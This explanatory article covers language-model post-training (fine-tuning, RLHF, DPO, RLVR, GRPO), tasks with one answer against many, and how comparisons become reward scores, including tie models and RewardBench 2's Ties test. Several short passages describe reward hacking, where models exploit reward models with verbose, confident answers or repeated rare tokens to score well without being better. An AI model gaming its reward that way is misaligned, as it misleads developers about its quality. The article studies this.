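# Tasks with many acceptable answers and tasks with one correct answer in alignment training

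## How language models are trained on feedback

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then train it on feedback so that it answers people instead of continuing what they typed. This second stage, called post-training, gives a chatbot its style and much of its skill at mathematics and programming.

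The feedback takes different forms because the tasks differ. Four requests show the range:

- "How many divisors does 196 have?" The answer is nine, and a few lines of code can confirm it.
- "Name one Spanish-speaking country." Some twenty answers are right, and a short list settles which.
- "Write a metaphor about time." No list could hold all the good answers, and readers disagree about the best ones.
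- "Should I lend my brother money?" Much depends on the brother, the sum and the person asking, and two sensible advisers may still disagree.

Researchers call a task checkable, or verifiable, when a program or a fixed procedure can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. The divisor count is checkable. The metaphor is open-ended, meaning that it has many acceptable answers and no complete procedure for checking them. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on open-ended tasks as ambiguous, many-sided and not captured by any single deterministic criterion.

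### An answer is a sample

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, so the model implicitly assigns a probability to every answer it could write. A single reply is one draw from this distribution, so it can't show how varied the model's answers are.

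Suppose a model asked to name a Spanish-speaking country answers Spain 60 per cent of the time, Mexico 25 per cent and Peru 15 per cent. All three answers are correct, so the model would get full marks on a test of correctness, as would a model that always answered Spain. Nobody wants that sort of variety for the divisor count, where nearly all the probability should be on answers that state nine, though their wording can differ.

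Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities used to sample each token. At a temperature of one, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and higher temperatures narrow them. If each country is a single token, a temperature of one half turns the 60, 25 and 15 per cent above into roughly 81, 14 and 5, while a temperature of two gives roughly 47, 30 and 23. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which here is Spain.

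Temperature never changes which token ranks first, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable, including those that make no sense at that point in the sentence. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that very low temperatures can collapse a model's samples and that very high ones produce too many malformed answers. Raising the temperature is therefore a weak remedy for a model whose training has left almost all the probability on one metaphor. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature that a user sets, and so does the later Claude Sonnet 5. The variety that users of these models get depends on the probabilities that training produced and the settings the company chooses.

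### Learning from example answers

Developers call a language model that has not yet been post-trained a base model. Lambert illustrates its behavior with a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that Meta released in 2024, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama base model, answers in two sentences.

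Most of that change in format comes from the first step, supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to give each token of the example answer a higher probability. The calculation is the same as in the original training, except that it leaves out the tokens of the request. The model learns to imitate complete answers. It doesn't write any itself at this stage, and the data doesn't label any other answer as worse. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern in 2022, used about ten thousand examples, most of them written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million two years later, most of them written by other models.

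For the divisor count, a person writing an example answer might factor 196 into two twos and two sevens, note that a divisor can contain each prime zero, one or two times, and multiply three by three. For the metaphor, one writer might compare time to a river. If other writers in the data compare it to a landlord or a slow thief, training pushes the model to spread its probability over all of these comparisons. If every writer chose the river, the model learns to use that comparison. Fine-tuning handles both requests the same way, by training the model on the answers developers supply without checking whether better ones exist.

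### Learning from comparisons

Writing good example answers is slow, and people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

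Developers collect feedback by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Some also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer was preferred. These comparisons train a reward model, which is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, or score, for a request and its answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The usual formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the gap between the two scores.

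A preferred answer may be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. If one draft says that 196 has eight divisors and another says twelve, both are wrong (it has nine), but the annotator can still prefer the draft with the clearer working, and the reward model will learn from that choice. That error can at least be checked, whereas no such fact settles which of two metaphors is better. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, contrasting the question of which is better with the question of who is president. Similarly, an annotator comparing two pieces of advice about a loan involving someone's brother has to choose without having met the brother.

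Someone must judge the answers, and the reward model learns to imitate those judgements. Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good, and that a model in training can exploit the difference. The judge is now often a language model, called an LLM judge. Since GPT-4, language models have compared answers consistently enough for developers to give them much of the work. How the leading companies now divide the work between people and models is not public.

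In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes its own answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. Each score is one number for the whole answer and doesn't show why the answer earned it, so the update rewards a metaphor that scored well because it was long just as it rewards one that scored well because it was fresh.

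A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained against it for too long can learn to give answers that score well without being any better. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Developers therefore add a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, most often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is large when the new model favours text that had low probability under the reference model. A setting called beta controls the penalty's strength. A larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model, which leaves it less room to raise its score.

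Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of answers to adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round produce the largest updates, and beta again controls how far the model moves. DPO usually trains on a fixed collection of pairs, without the model writing new answers, so it needs much less compute and is simpler to run. Llama 3 and Tülu 3 both used it.

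DPO still needs a judge for the metaphor task, because someone must first choose the landlord metaphor over the river metaphor. For the divisor count, a program can build the preference pairs without a judge by labeling a correct answer as preferred and a wrong answer as rejected.

### Learning from a program's check

When a program can check whether an answer is correct, it can replace the reward model used in RLHF. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert and his colleagues named it in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, although the underlying idea is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. For example, a model asked how many positive divisors 196 has writes out its working and puts the final answer in an agreed place. A short piece of code extracts the answer and gives a reward of one if it is nine and zero otherwise. The code does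 not check the working, so a correct answer reached by luck gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

The method's developers first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but many tasks have no single true answer to compare with. Thousands of different programs can compute the same function, and the same set of tests can check any of them. Naming a Spanish-speaking country is a similar task, because about twenty answers are right and a program can check a reply against a list.

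Many developers run RLVR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The model answers the same request several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. If six of eight attempts at the divisor count give the correct answer, nine, and two give ten, the average reward is 0.75. Each correct attempt gets an upward push of about 0.6, and each wrong one a downward push of about 1.7. If all eight attempts are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the request. Many developers therefore filter their training problems beforehand, keeping those that the model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

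No checking function can return a one or a zero for the quality of a metaphor, but GRPO accepts any numerical reward, so a developer can use a reward model instead. Eight right answers to the divisor question leave the model unchanged because they all receive the same reward, but eight good metaphors will almost never receive exactly the same score. Some of them fall below the average, and the model becomes less likely to produce them, even if any reader would have accepted them. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so a group with tiny differences produces updates as large as a group with big ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

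Training with a reward model calls for more restraint than training on answers that can be checked, because a high score from a reward model is easier to fake than a correct count. Lambert reports that many teams training models for long reasoning have dropped the KL penalty so that the model can explore further from its starting point. Dropping it may not be safe for a task like writing a metaphor, since the reasons for the penalty still hold wherever a reward model supplies the score.

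### One model for both

Developers have combined these steps in different ways. InstructGPT's developers trained it on example answers, then built a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3's developers followed the example answers with about a million preference pairs and then a short run of RLVR on some ten thousand requests. For DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, developers moved large-scale RLVR close to the start of training. They then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 filtered samples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with reinforcement learning that mixed program checks and reward models. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train specialists for separate domains, then train one final model to learn from all of them and answer users' requests. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

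The training mixture makes a large difference. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rewards on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an LLM judge compares replies to everyday requests. Training on mathematics problems with a checking program gave a score of 29.9. Replacing the program with a reward model, still on mathematics problems, raised the score only to 34.3, while combining a reward model with chat requests raised it to 61.2. Better open-ended answers therefore seem to require both open-ended training requests and a reward model to score the replies. But the AlpacaEval judge compares only single replies, so a model could score well even if it gave every user the same metaphor.

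Can one training pipeline teach a model both to count divisors and to write metaphors, without limiting the model to a few favourite metaphors or scoring them more precisely than anyone can judge their quality?

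## How many answers are acceptable, and whether they can be checked

Some tasks have one correct answer but aren't checkable, and others are checkable but have many acceptable answers. The divisor count and the metaphor alone make having one answer and being checkable look like the same property, and the common shorthand of "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks encourages this mistake.

The acceptable set of a request contains all the answers that a competent and fair judge would accept. For the divisor count, every answer in the set states nine. For "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the set covers about twenty countries. The size of the set doesn't determine whether answers can be checked. A set can be huge and easy to check, or it can contain a single answer that nobody can identify.

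Suppose five countries form a ring, so that each borders two others, and the task is to colour them with three colours so that no neighbours match. Computer scientists call this graph colouring. There are 30 ways to do it, all equally good, and a program can check any proposed colouring by looking at the five borders. On large maps, finding a colouring can require an enormous search, but checking one still takes a single pass over the borders.

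By contrast, some historical questions have one correct answer that can't be checked. Richard III of England either did or did not order the killing of his two young nephews, who disappeared from the Tower of London in 1483, but the surviving evidence doesn't settle which. A fair judge might pass a reply that sets out the evidence and withholds a verdict, but that reply would describe what historians know and leave open what happened to the boys.

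| | A procedure can check the answer | No procedure settles it |
|---|---|---|
| **One right answer** | How many divisors does 196 have? | Did Richard III have his nephews killed? |
| **Many acceptable answers** | Colour this map with three colours. Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Write a metaphor about time. Should I lend my brother money? |

These boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. The number of Spanish-speaking countries depends on whether the judge requires Spanish to be an official language, which rules out the United States despite its tens of millions of Spanish speakers. Whether an answer can be checked depends on what the checker has available. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with a way to check answers, such as a programming task with tests, from problems such as competition mathematics, where the checker needs the known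 answer. A program can check the divisor count without an answer key by trying every number up to 196.

### Which property makes training easy

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He notes that checking an answer is often much less work than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but moments to check. Sometimes the two take about the same effort, as with adding two 900-digit numbers, and sometimes checking is harder. It is easy to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

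Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions: everyone agrees on what good solutions are, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank by quality. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests. These materials don't always cover every acceptable answer. For "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would help, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones.

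His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks that could count against the law. His explanation, that quick, reliable checks let a model take many training steps and learn a lot from each, is more persuasive. He calls the relationship "proportional" but offers no measurements, so it is best read as a strong tendency.

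Wei's law concerns whether answers can be checked, not how many are acceptable. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, has a great many candidate answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and tests them, worked on this problem, and any valid packing can be scored by the size of its outer hexagon. The 30 colourings of the ring are no obstacle to training either. The question about Richard III has only one true answer but would make a poor training task, because nobody can tell which replies to reward.

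Wei's law also leaves out variety in the answers, so a model that colours the ring the same way every time, or always answers Spain, has solved the task in his sense. His condition about ranking fits such tasks badly because a correctness check gives all twenty or so countries the same mark. Any ranking among them would have to come from some other standard.

### Which answers count as different

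Counting acceptable answers requires deciding which ones are really the same. "Nine" and "196 has nine divisors" differ only in wording. Two poems about the sea could share very few words and still seem like the same poem. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that what makes two answers meaningfully different depends on the task, and it sorts requests into eight categories, each with its own standard.

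| Category | Example | What makes two answers meaningfully different | Can a procedure check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-specified answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing: the answer should stay the same | Yes |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct answer | Yes |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | A different option | Yes |
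| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different way of solving it | Yes |
| Problem or design with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | A different solution or way of reaching one | Partly |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective | Partly |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements, such as genre, tone or theme | No |
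| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different viewpoint | No |

The divisor count has its own category because there is more than one way to reach the answer, nine. One response might factor 196 into primes, while another might list the pairs that multiply to 196 (1 and 196, 2 and 98, 4 and 49, 7 and 28, 14 and 14) and count the distinct numbers. A student could learn something from seeing both. The metaphor belongs under creative writing and the loan question under advice.

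Jain and colleagues arrange the categories along a single scale of verifiability. The rows for countries and dice show that a task can have many answers and still be checkable. No row is reserved for questions with one true answer that nobody can confirm. The question about Richard III would presumably fall under the encyclopedia questions, where "he did it" and "he didn't" would count as two factual perspectives, though they can't both be true. Jain and colleagues do warn that a model pursuing the wrong sort of variety on such questions could misrepresent historical events. They also use the categories to prompt models for the kind of variety that suits each task.

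To test whether ordinary readers draw the same distinctions, 22 professional data labellers were hired to mark the same 105 pairs of answers, fifteen from each of seven categories, as "same" or "different". Eleven used their own sense of whether a user would find the difference meaningful, and the other eleven also saw the standard for each category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the written standards largely agree with what people notice without seeing them.

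The researchers then compared the unprompted group's verdicts with several automatic measures. One was an LLM judge that was given the category's standard, and they tried three models as the judge. A vocabulary measure counted the words the two answers shared. An embedding measure converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance between the two lists.

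| Correlation with human majority | All seven categories | One well-specified answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges with the category's standard | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Embedding measure | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Vocabulary measure | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

(In their introduction, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the embedding and vocabulary measures, 0.81 and 0.67.)

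The judges' biggest advantage is on questions with a single answer. Two replies that both name Mexico can use different sentences, and a measure that counts words will treat them as different. The advantage mostly disappears on creative writing, where two of the three judges did worse than the embedding measure. People also found this category the hardest, since it is less clear whether two poems are the same than whether two replies name the same country. Labellers working without the standards agreed 74 per cent of the time on creative writing, compared with 99 per cent on questions with one answer.

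This is a small study, and a perfect score in one category comes from only fifteen pairs. All the answers came from one model, GPT-4o, and the researchers picked shorter ones to save time. They also dropped the category that contains the divisor count, because several labellers said they didn't know enough mathematics to follow the solutions. The study therefore can't show whether people see a second way of counting divisors as a meaningfully different answer. The researchers also helped the judges by telling them which category each request belonged to. When models had to work out the category themselves, three commercial models agreed with the human label for 82 to 86 per cent of requests, and two small open models agreed for only about half.

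### One reply can need both sameness and variety

Putting a whole request in one category can hide differences between the parts of a good reply. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Every reply should give the same medical facts, such as which drugs interact badly, and refuse to suggest dangerous doses. The suggested treatments should vary, from medicines to therapy and other options, because different treatments help different people.

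Dhingra judges variation in replies by whether it helps or hurts the reply's purpose. She distinguishes four purposes: getting facts right, being useful or engaging to the user, representing people fairly, and staying safe. Variation usually hurts accuracy and safety and usually helps the other two. The pain question involves three of these purposes. Dhingra doesn't offer a way to settle conflicts between them, and her paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiments, but the example suggests that a request need not be wholly open or wholly closed.

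Variety can also appear either within a single reply that lays out several treatments, or between replies, with the model suggesting a different treatment each time someone asks. Dhingra cites research suggesting that current models lean towards the single broad reply at the expense of variation between replies. Variation between replies would be little use to the person in pain, since most people ask once and need to see the options side by side. But someone who asks for a metaphor doesn't want five in one paragraph, so the variety has to come from one request to the next.

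### Why more than one answer is acceptable

A request can have many acceptable answers because the person asking is indifferent to which one they get. For example, someone who needs a Spanish-speaking country for a quiz can use either Peru or Spain, so picking one at random does no harm.

Other requests leave out information about a person that would decide the right answer. For example, the best Mother's Day gift depends on the mother. Dhingra also describes requests whose meaning is unclear, such as who was president of the United States in 2025, when Joe Biden held the office until 20 January and Donald Trump held it after that. For both kinds of request, more information would shrink the set of acceptable answers, sometimes to one.

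Then there are requests on which reasonable people disagree because they hold different values. Here more information may not shrink the set at all.

The loan question contains all of these. If the reply suggests putting the loan in writing, with repayments on the first of each month, the exact date is a matter of indifference, because the fifteenth would do just as well. Whether to lend at all depends on facts about the people involved. "Yes, lend him the full amount" might be good advice for someone with plenty of savings, but it is not an acceptable answer if the loan would leave the asker unable to pay the rent.

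Sensible advisers may still disagree once they know that the asker can afford to lose the money, that the brother has just lost his job, and that he has repaid one of two earlier loans. One says that family comes first and that the asker should lend the money without expecting it back. Another says that a third loan would keep the brother dependent and damage the relationship. They may agree about everything that is likely to happen and still weigh loyalty and independence differently, in which case more financial information won't resolve their disagreement.

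Even when several answers are acceptable, it matters how a model chooses among them. If a model randomly told half of its users to lend and half to refuse, each reply might look acceptable on its own, but the advice would be terrible because it would ignore users' circumstances. The model could instead ask for the missing facts, set out both views or commit to one of them. Which of these is best depends on what makes good advice, not on how many answers are acceptable.

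### Options that are neither ranked nor equal

The conflict between the two advisers can also arise within one person. The asker might know all the relevant facts, care about both loyalty and independence, and still find neither option better. That doesn't necessarily mean the options are equally good.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang challenges the assumption that two things can be compared only if one is better or they are equally good. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each seems more creative in some respects, and neither is obviously more creative overall. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) gives the example of tasting a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finding that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream definitely improves the pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now taste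 better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither tastes better, in which case the original two weren't equally good.

The same test works on the loan. Suppose lending and refusing seem evenly matched, and then the brother offers to repay the money a month sooner, which makes lending a little better. If the two options had been equal, this improvement should decide the matter, but someone who was torn before the offer will probably still be torn.

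One explanation is that the two options have a ranking and the chooser doesn't know it. That is often part of the explanation with loans. Chang's dessert example is meant to rule it out, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now. Other philosophers say that two options can't be compared at all if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang thinks some such options can be compared, and calls them "on a par", meaning that there is a real difference between them but it doesn't favour either one.

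Chang's argument that they remain comparable starts with Mozart, who was clearly more creative than a thoroughly bad sculptor. If the sculptor improved in small steps, he could eventually match Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must still be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this is the old puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that her cases don't depend on vague words in that way. The dispute about comparability remains open, but either way, the dessert test shows that two options can be unranked without being equal.

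Single reward scores cannot represent a person who neither prefers one of two options nor likes both equally, because either one score is higher or the two are the same. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a "preferential gap". Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Equal scores come closest to expressing the gap, but then the slightest improvement to one option puts it ahead, whereas a person who is torn would still be torn after such a small change. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences have these gaps, and concludes that a single scale is at best an approximation.

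One suggested alternative is to give each option a range of values instead of a point. If lending scores between 4 and 7 and refusing between 5 and 8, the ranges overlap and neither option ranks higher. If lending is raised to between 4.2 and 7.2, the ranges still overlap, as the dessert test requires. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't represent parity, so they may show that a ranking is missing without capturing the relation she has in mind.

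Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, proposes using several reward models that weigh the same values slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. For example, lending money might score 8 for loyalty and 3 for financial safety, while refusing scores 3 and 7. A model that gives loyalty 50 per cent of the weight scores lending higher, at 5.5 to 5.0. One that gives loyalty 40 per cent scores refusing higher, at 5.4 to 5.0. If the safety score for lending rises from 3 to 3.2, the two models still rank the options differently. Wang hasn't built this system. It also differs from polling people who disagree. Wang points out that ethics experts could all agree on which values matter, and all agree that no exact set of weights is the correct one.

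Economists reply that people can always be made to choose. As the dissertation abstract *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* puts it, an undecided person who must pick one of two options will pick something, and someone with a complete ranking could have picked the same thing. On this view, the gap in the person's ranking makes no difference to behaviour. The reply also matters in practice for language models, because a model has to send the user some answer.

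But forcing someone to choose doesn't show that they had a ranking beforehand. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer can sometimes distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by watching what people choose. In the loan example, a second choice can help, because someone who is indifferent between lending and refusing should lend once the terms improve, whereas someone who is torn may still refuse. A developer who collects only one choice per pair never sees that second choice. Adding a button for "neither better nor equal" might help, though Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish that condition from being unsure or not minding.

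Wang's example is a choice of holiday. A person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have been unable to rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or may have been torn at first and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. An annotator choosing between "lend him the money" and "don't" can be in any of these positions, and the click in the training data will be the same in all three cases.

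## False precision: scores finer than the judgements behind them

Reward-model training turns annotators' judgements into numerical scores. Suppose the trained reward model scores "lend him the money" at 2.31 and "don't" at 2.27. The gap of 0.04 looks like a measured difference in quality, and reinforcement learning will favour the higher-scoring reply, even if no annotator thought either was better.

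A score, ranking or answer has false precision when it is more definite than the judgements or facts behind it allow. Noise and bias are different faults. Noise is random scatter, as when tired raters misread a reply or hit the wrong button, and collecting four times as many ratings halves it. Bias pushes scores consistently in one direction. More ratings don't reduce it, but someone who finds the cause can correct for it. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on replies that eight language models had written to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to favour text from the language model they were built on.

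In a case of pure false precision, no correct value exists at the score's level of detail. If ten thousand people choose between two good metaphors about time, the result will show the share who prefer the first to within about one percentage point, but that doesn't make one metaphor better by a matching amount. A developer who mistakes false precision for noise will pay for more ratings, when the remedy is to ask raters something different or to stop acting on small gaps.

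### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley-Terry model links the scores of two answers, rA and rB, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. A 60 per cent share corresponds to a gap of 0.41, 75 per cent to 1.10 and 90 per cent to 2.20.

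Training minimises a penalty for each comparison, log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. When 60 raters choose A and 40 choose B, the total penalty is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher than B. With only one vote, the penalty keeps shrinking however far apart the scores move. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends and because the same network has to fit many other pairs. A single vote doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the answer, so the final size of the gap depends heavily on these two limits.

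In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that, for role-playing chatbots, the formula treats every pair of replies alike, however much they differ in quality. In their example, three language models continue a scene between two characters from the manga *Naruto*, and the replies differ in ways that make them hard to rank. Their method requires a bigger gap between the two scores when the reward model is more confident, and it beat the plain formula by 13 per cent at ranking replies. But that confidence comes from the model's own text predictions, not from asking raters how strongly they preferred one reply.

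Now suppose that 100 people compare two replies to "Should I lend my brother money?" and 50 prefer each. The fitted gap is ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. At least two quite different situations produce this result:

- Both replies recommend a written agreement, one with repayments on the first of the month and the other on the fifteenth. All 100 raters are indifferent and click at random.
- Reply A says to lend the money and reply B says to refuse. Fifty raters strongly favour A and find B heartless, while the other fifty strongly favour B and find A reckless.

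In the first situation, a model can give either reply, and the developer has nothing to fix. In the second, a model that picks at random gives about half its users advice they would consider bad. The score gap is the same in both situations, so the developer can't use it to tell which one applies.

A third reply makes the loss of information clearer. Suppose each camp would give its favourite 9 out of 10 and the other side's reply 1, while everyone would give 6 to reply C, which sets out both views. Half the raters prefer A to C and half prefer C to A, and the same is true of B and C. Because the comparisons record only which reply each rater prefers, and not by how much, all three replies tie with a gap of zero, even though everyone finds C decent and half the raters strongly dislike A.

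Developers could easily tell whether raters are indifferent or split into two camps. If the same raters saw the pair again a week later, about half of the indifferent ones would switch, while members of the two camps would mostly choose the same answer again. Marks out of ten or an "equally good" button would also show the difference.

### Letting raters declare a tie

The standard model cannot represent a verdict of "equally good", because its probabilities that a rater will prefer A or prefer B always add up to one. It can give two answers the same score, but this predicts that raters will split evenly between them, not that they will call the answers equal.

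Statisticians worked out how to include ties decades ago. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 adds a number called theta, which is at least one:

P(A preferred) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + theta × exp(rB))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When theta is one, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. When theta is two and the scores are equal, A, B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If theta is still two but A leads by one point, A wins 57.6 per cent of the time, B wins 15.5 per cent and 26.9 per cent are ties. Theta can be read as a threshold, where raters state a preference only when they perceive a large enough difference.

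Davidson's 1970 model makes ties most likely when scores are close but does not change the odds among raters who choose a side. At a score gap of one, those raters favour A by 2.7 to 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model, whereas the Rao-Kupper figures above imply 3.7 to 1.

A tie button would separate the two groups of loan raters, since the indifferent raters would produce 100 ties and the two camps would produce none. But a model fitted with one theta for the whole dataset would still lose the distinction, because the two responses in each pair would get equal scores, so the predicted chance of a tie would be the same for both pairs. To preserve the distinction, a developer would have to keep the raw counts or let theta vary by request.

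Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters who see a tie but must choose pick at random, and prove that this makes the measured gap between scores too small. With theta, which sets how often answers tie, at two, a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.90. With theta at five, which means that equally scored answers tie two thirds of the time, it shrinks to about 0.58. So forced choices don't inflate gaps when there are plenty of votes, and inflation comes instead from reading too much into a few votes.

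Liu and colleagues also give examples of near-ties in a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies only ask what kind the user has in mind. Other researchers had trained ten reward models on the dataset. The gap between the two replies' scores averaged 0.0027 across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so which reply scored higher depended largely on which model did the scoring. A developer who trains only one reward model sees a single gap, with no sign that another training run might have reversed it.

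Liu and colleagues got better results when they fine-tuned language models on preferences that included ties than when they used the standard formula. However, the tie labels came from language models, because human datasets with ties are scarce and expensive to make. Ties are especially common between answers from the same model. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024) uses a figure of 40 per cent for such pairs, and warns that leaving ties out forces a reward model to separate extremely similar responses. Reinforcement learning often requires a reward model to separate such responses, because the answers in a GRPO group all come from one model.

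### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones. The sixth, Ties, has 102 prompts the researchers wrote themselves, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Each has several right answers and several wrong ones.

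The Ties score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. Here are two invented reward models facing "Name one Spanish-speaking country":

| | Spain | Mexico | Peru | Brazil (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Gap between Peru and Brazil |
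|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Reward model 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Both reward models score every correct answer above Brazil, but only reward model 1 meets the second condition. If a language model gives each of the four answers once, GRPO with reward model 1 pushes Spain, Mexico and Peru up by 0.70, 0.58 and 0.45 and pushes Brazil down by 1.73. With reward model 2, Spain and Mexico go up by 1.36 and 0.52, while Brazil goes down by 1.15 and Peru by 0.73, so training makes Peru less likely even though it is a correct answer. Malik and colleagues justify the second condition by arguing that the signal for answering correctly should be stronger than the signal for giving less varied correct answers.

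This protection fades as the language model improves. Once it has stopped answering Brazil, a group might contain only Spain, Mexico and Peru. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so reward model 1's tiny gaps push Spain up and Peru down by 1.22 each. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, each push would be 0.2. A reward model can therefore pass the Ties test and still steer a language model towards Spain.

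A program that rewards every country on a list equally would do better on this question than either reward model. The Ties test relies on such questions because researchers can be sure that the right answers are equally right. Developers most need a reward model for metaphors, where nobody has such a list.

The scores that Malik and colleagues report show that the best systems overall are not the best at ties:

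| System | Average over six areas | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

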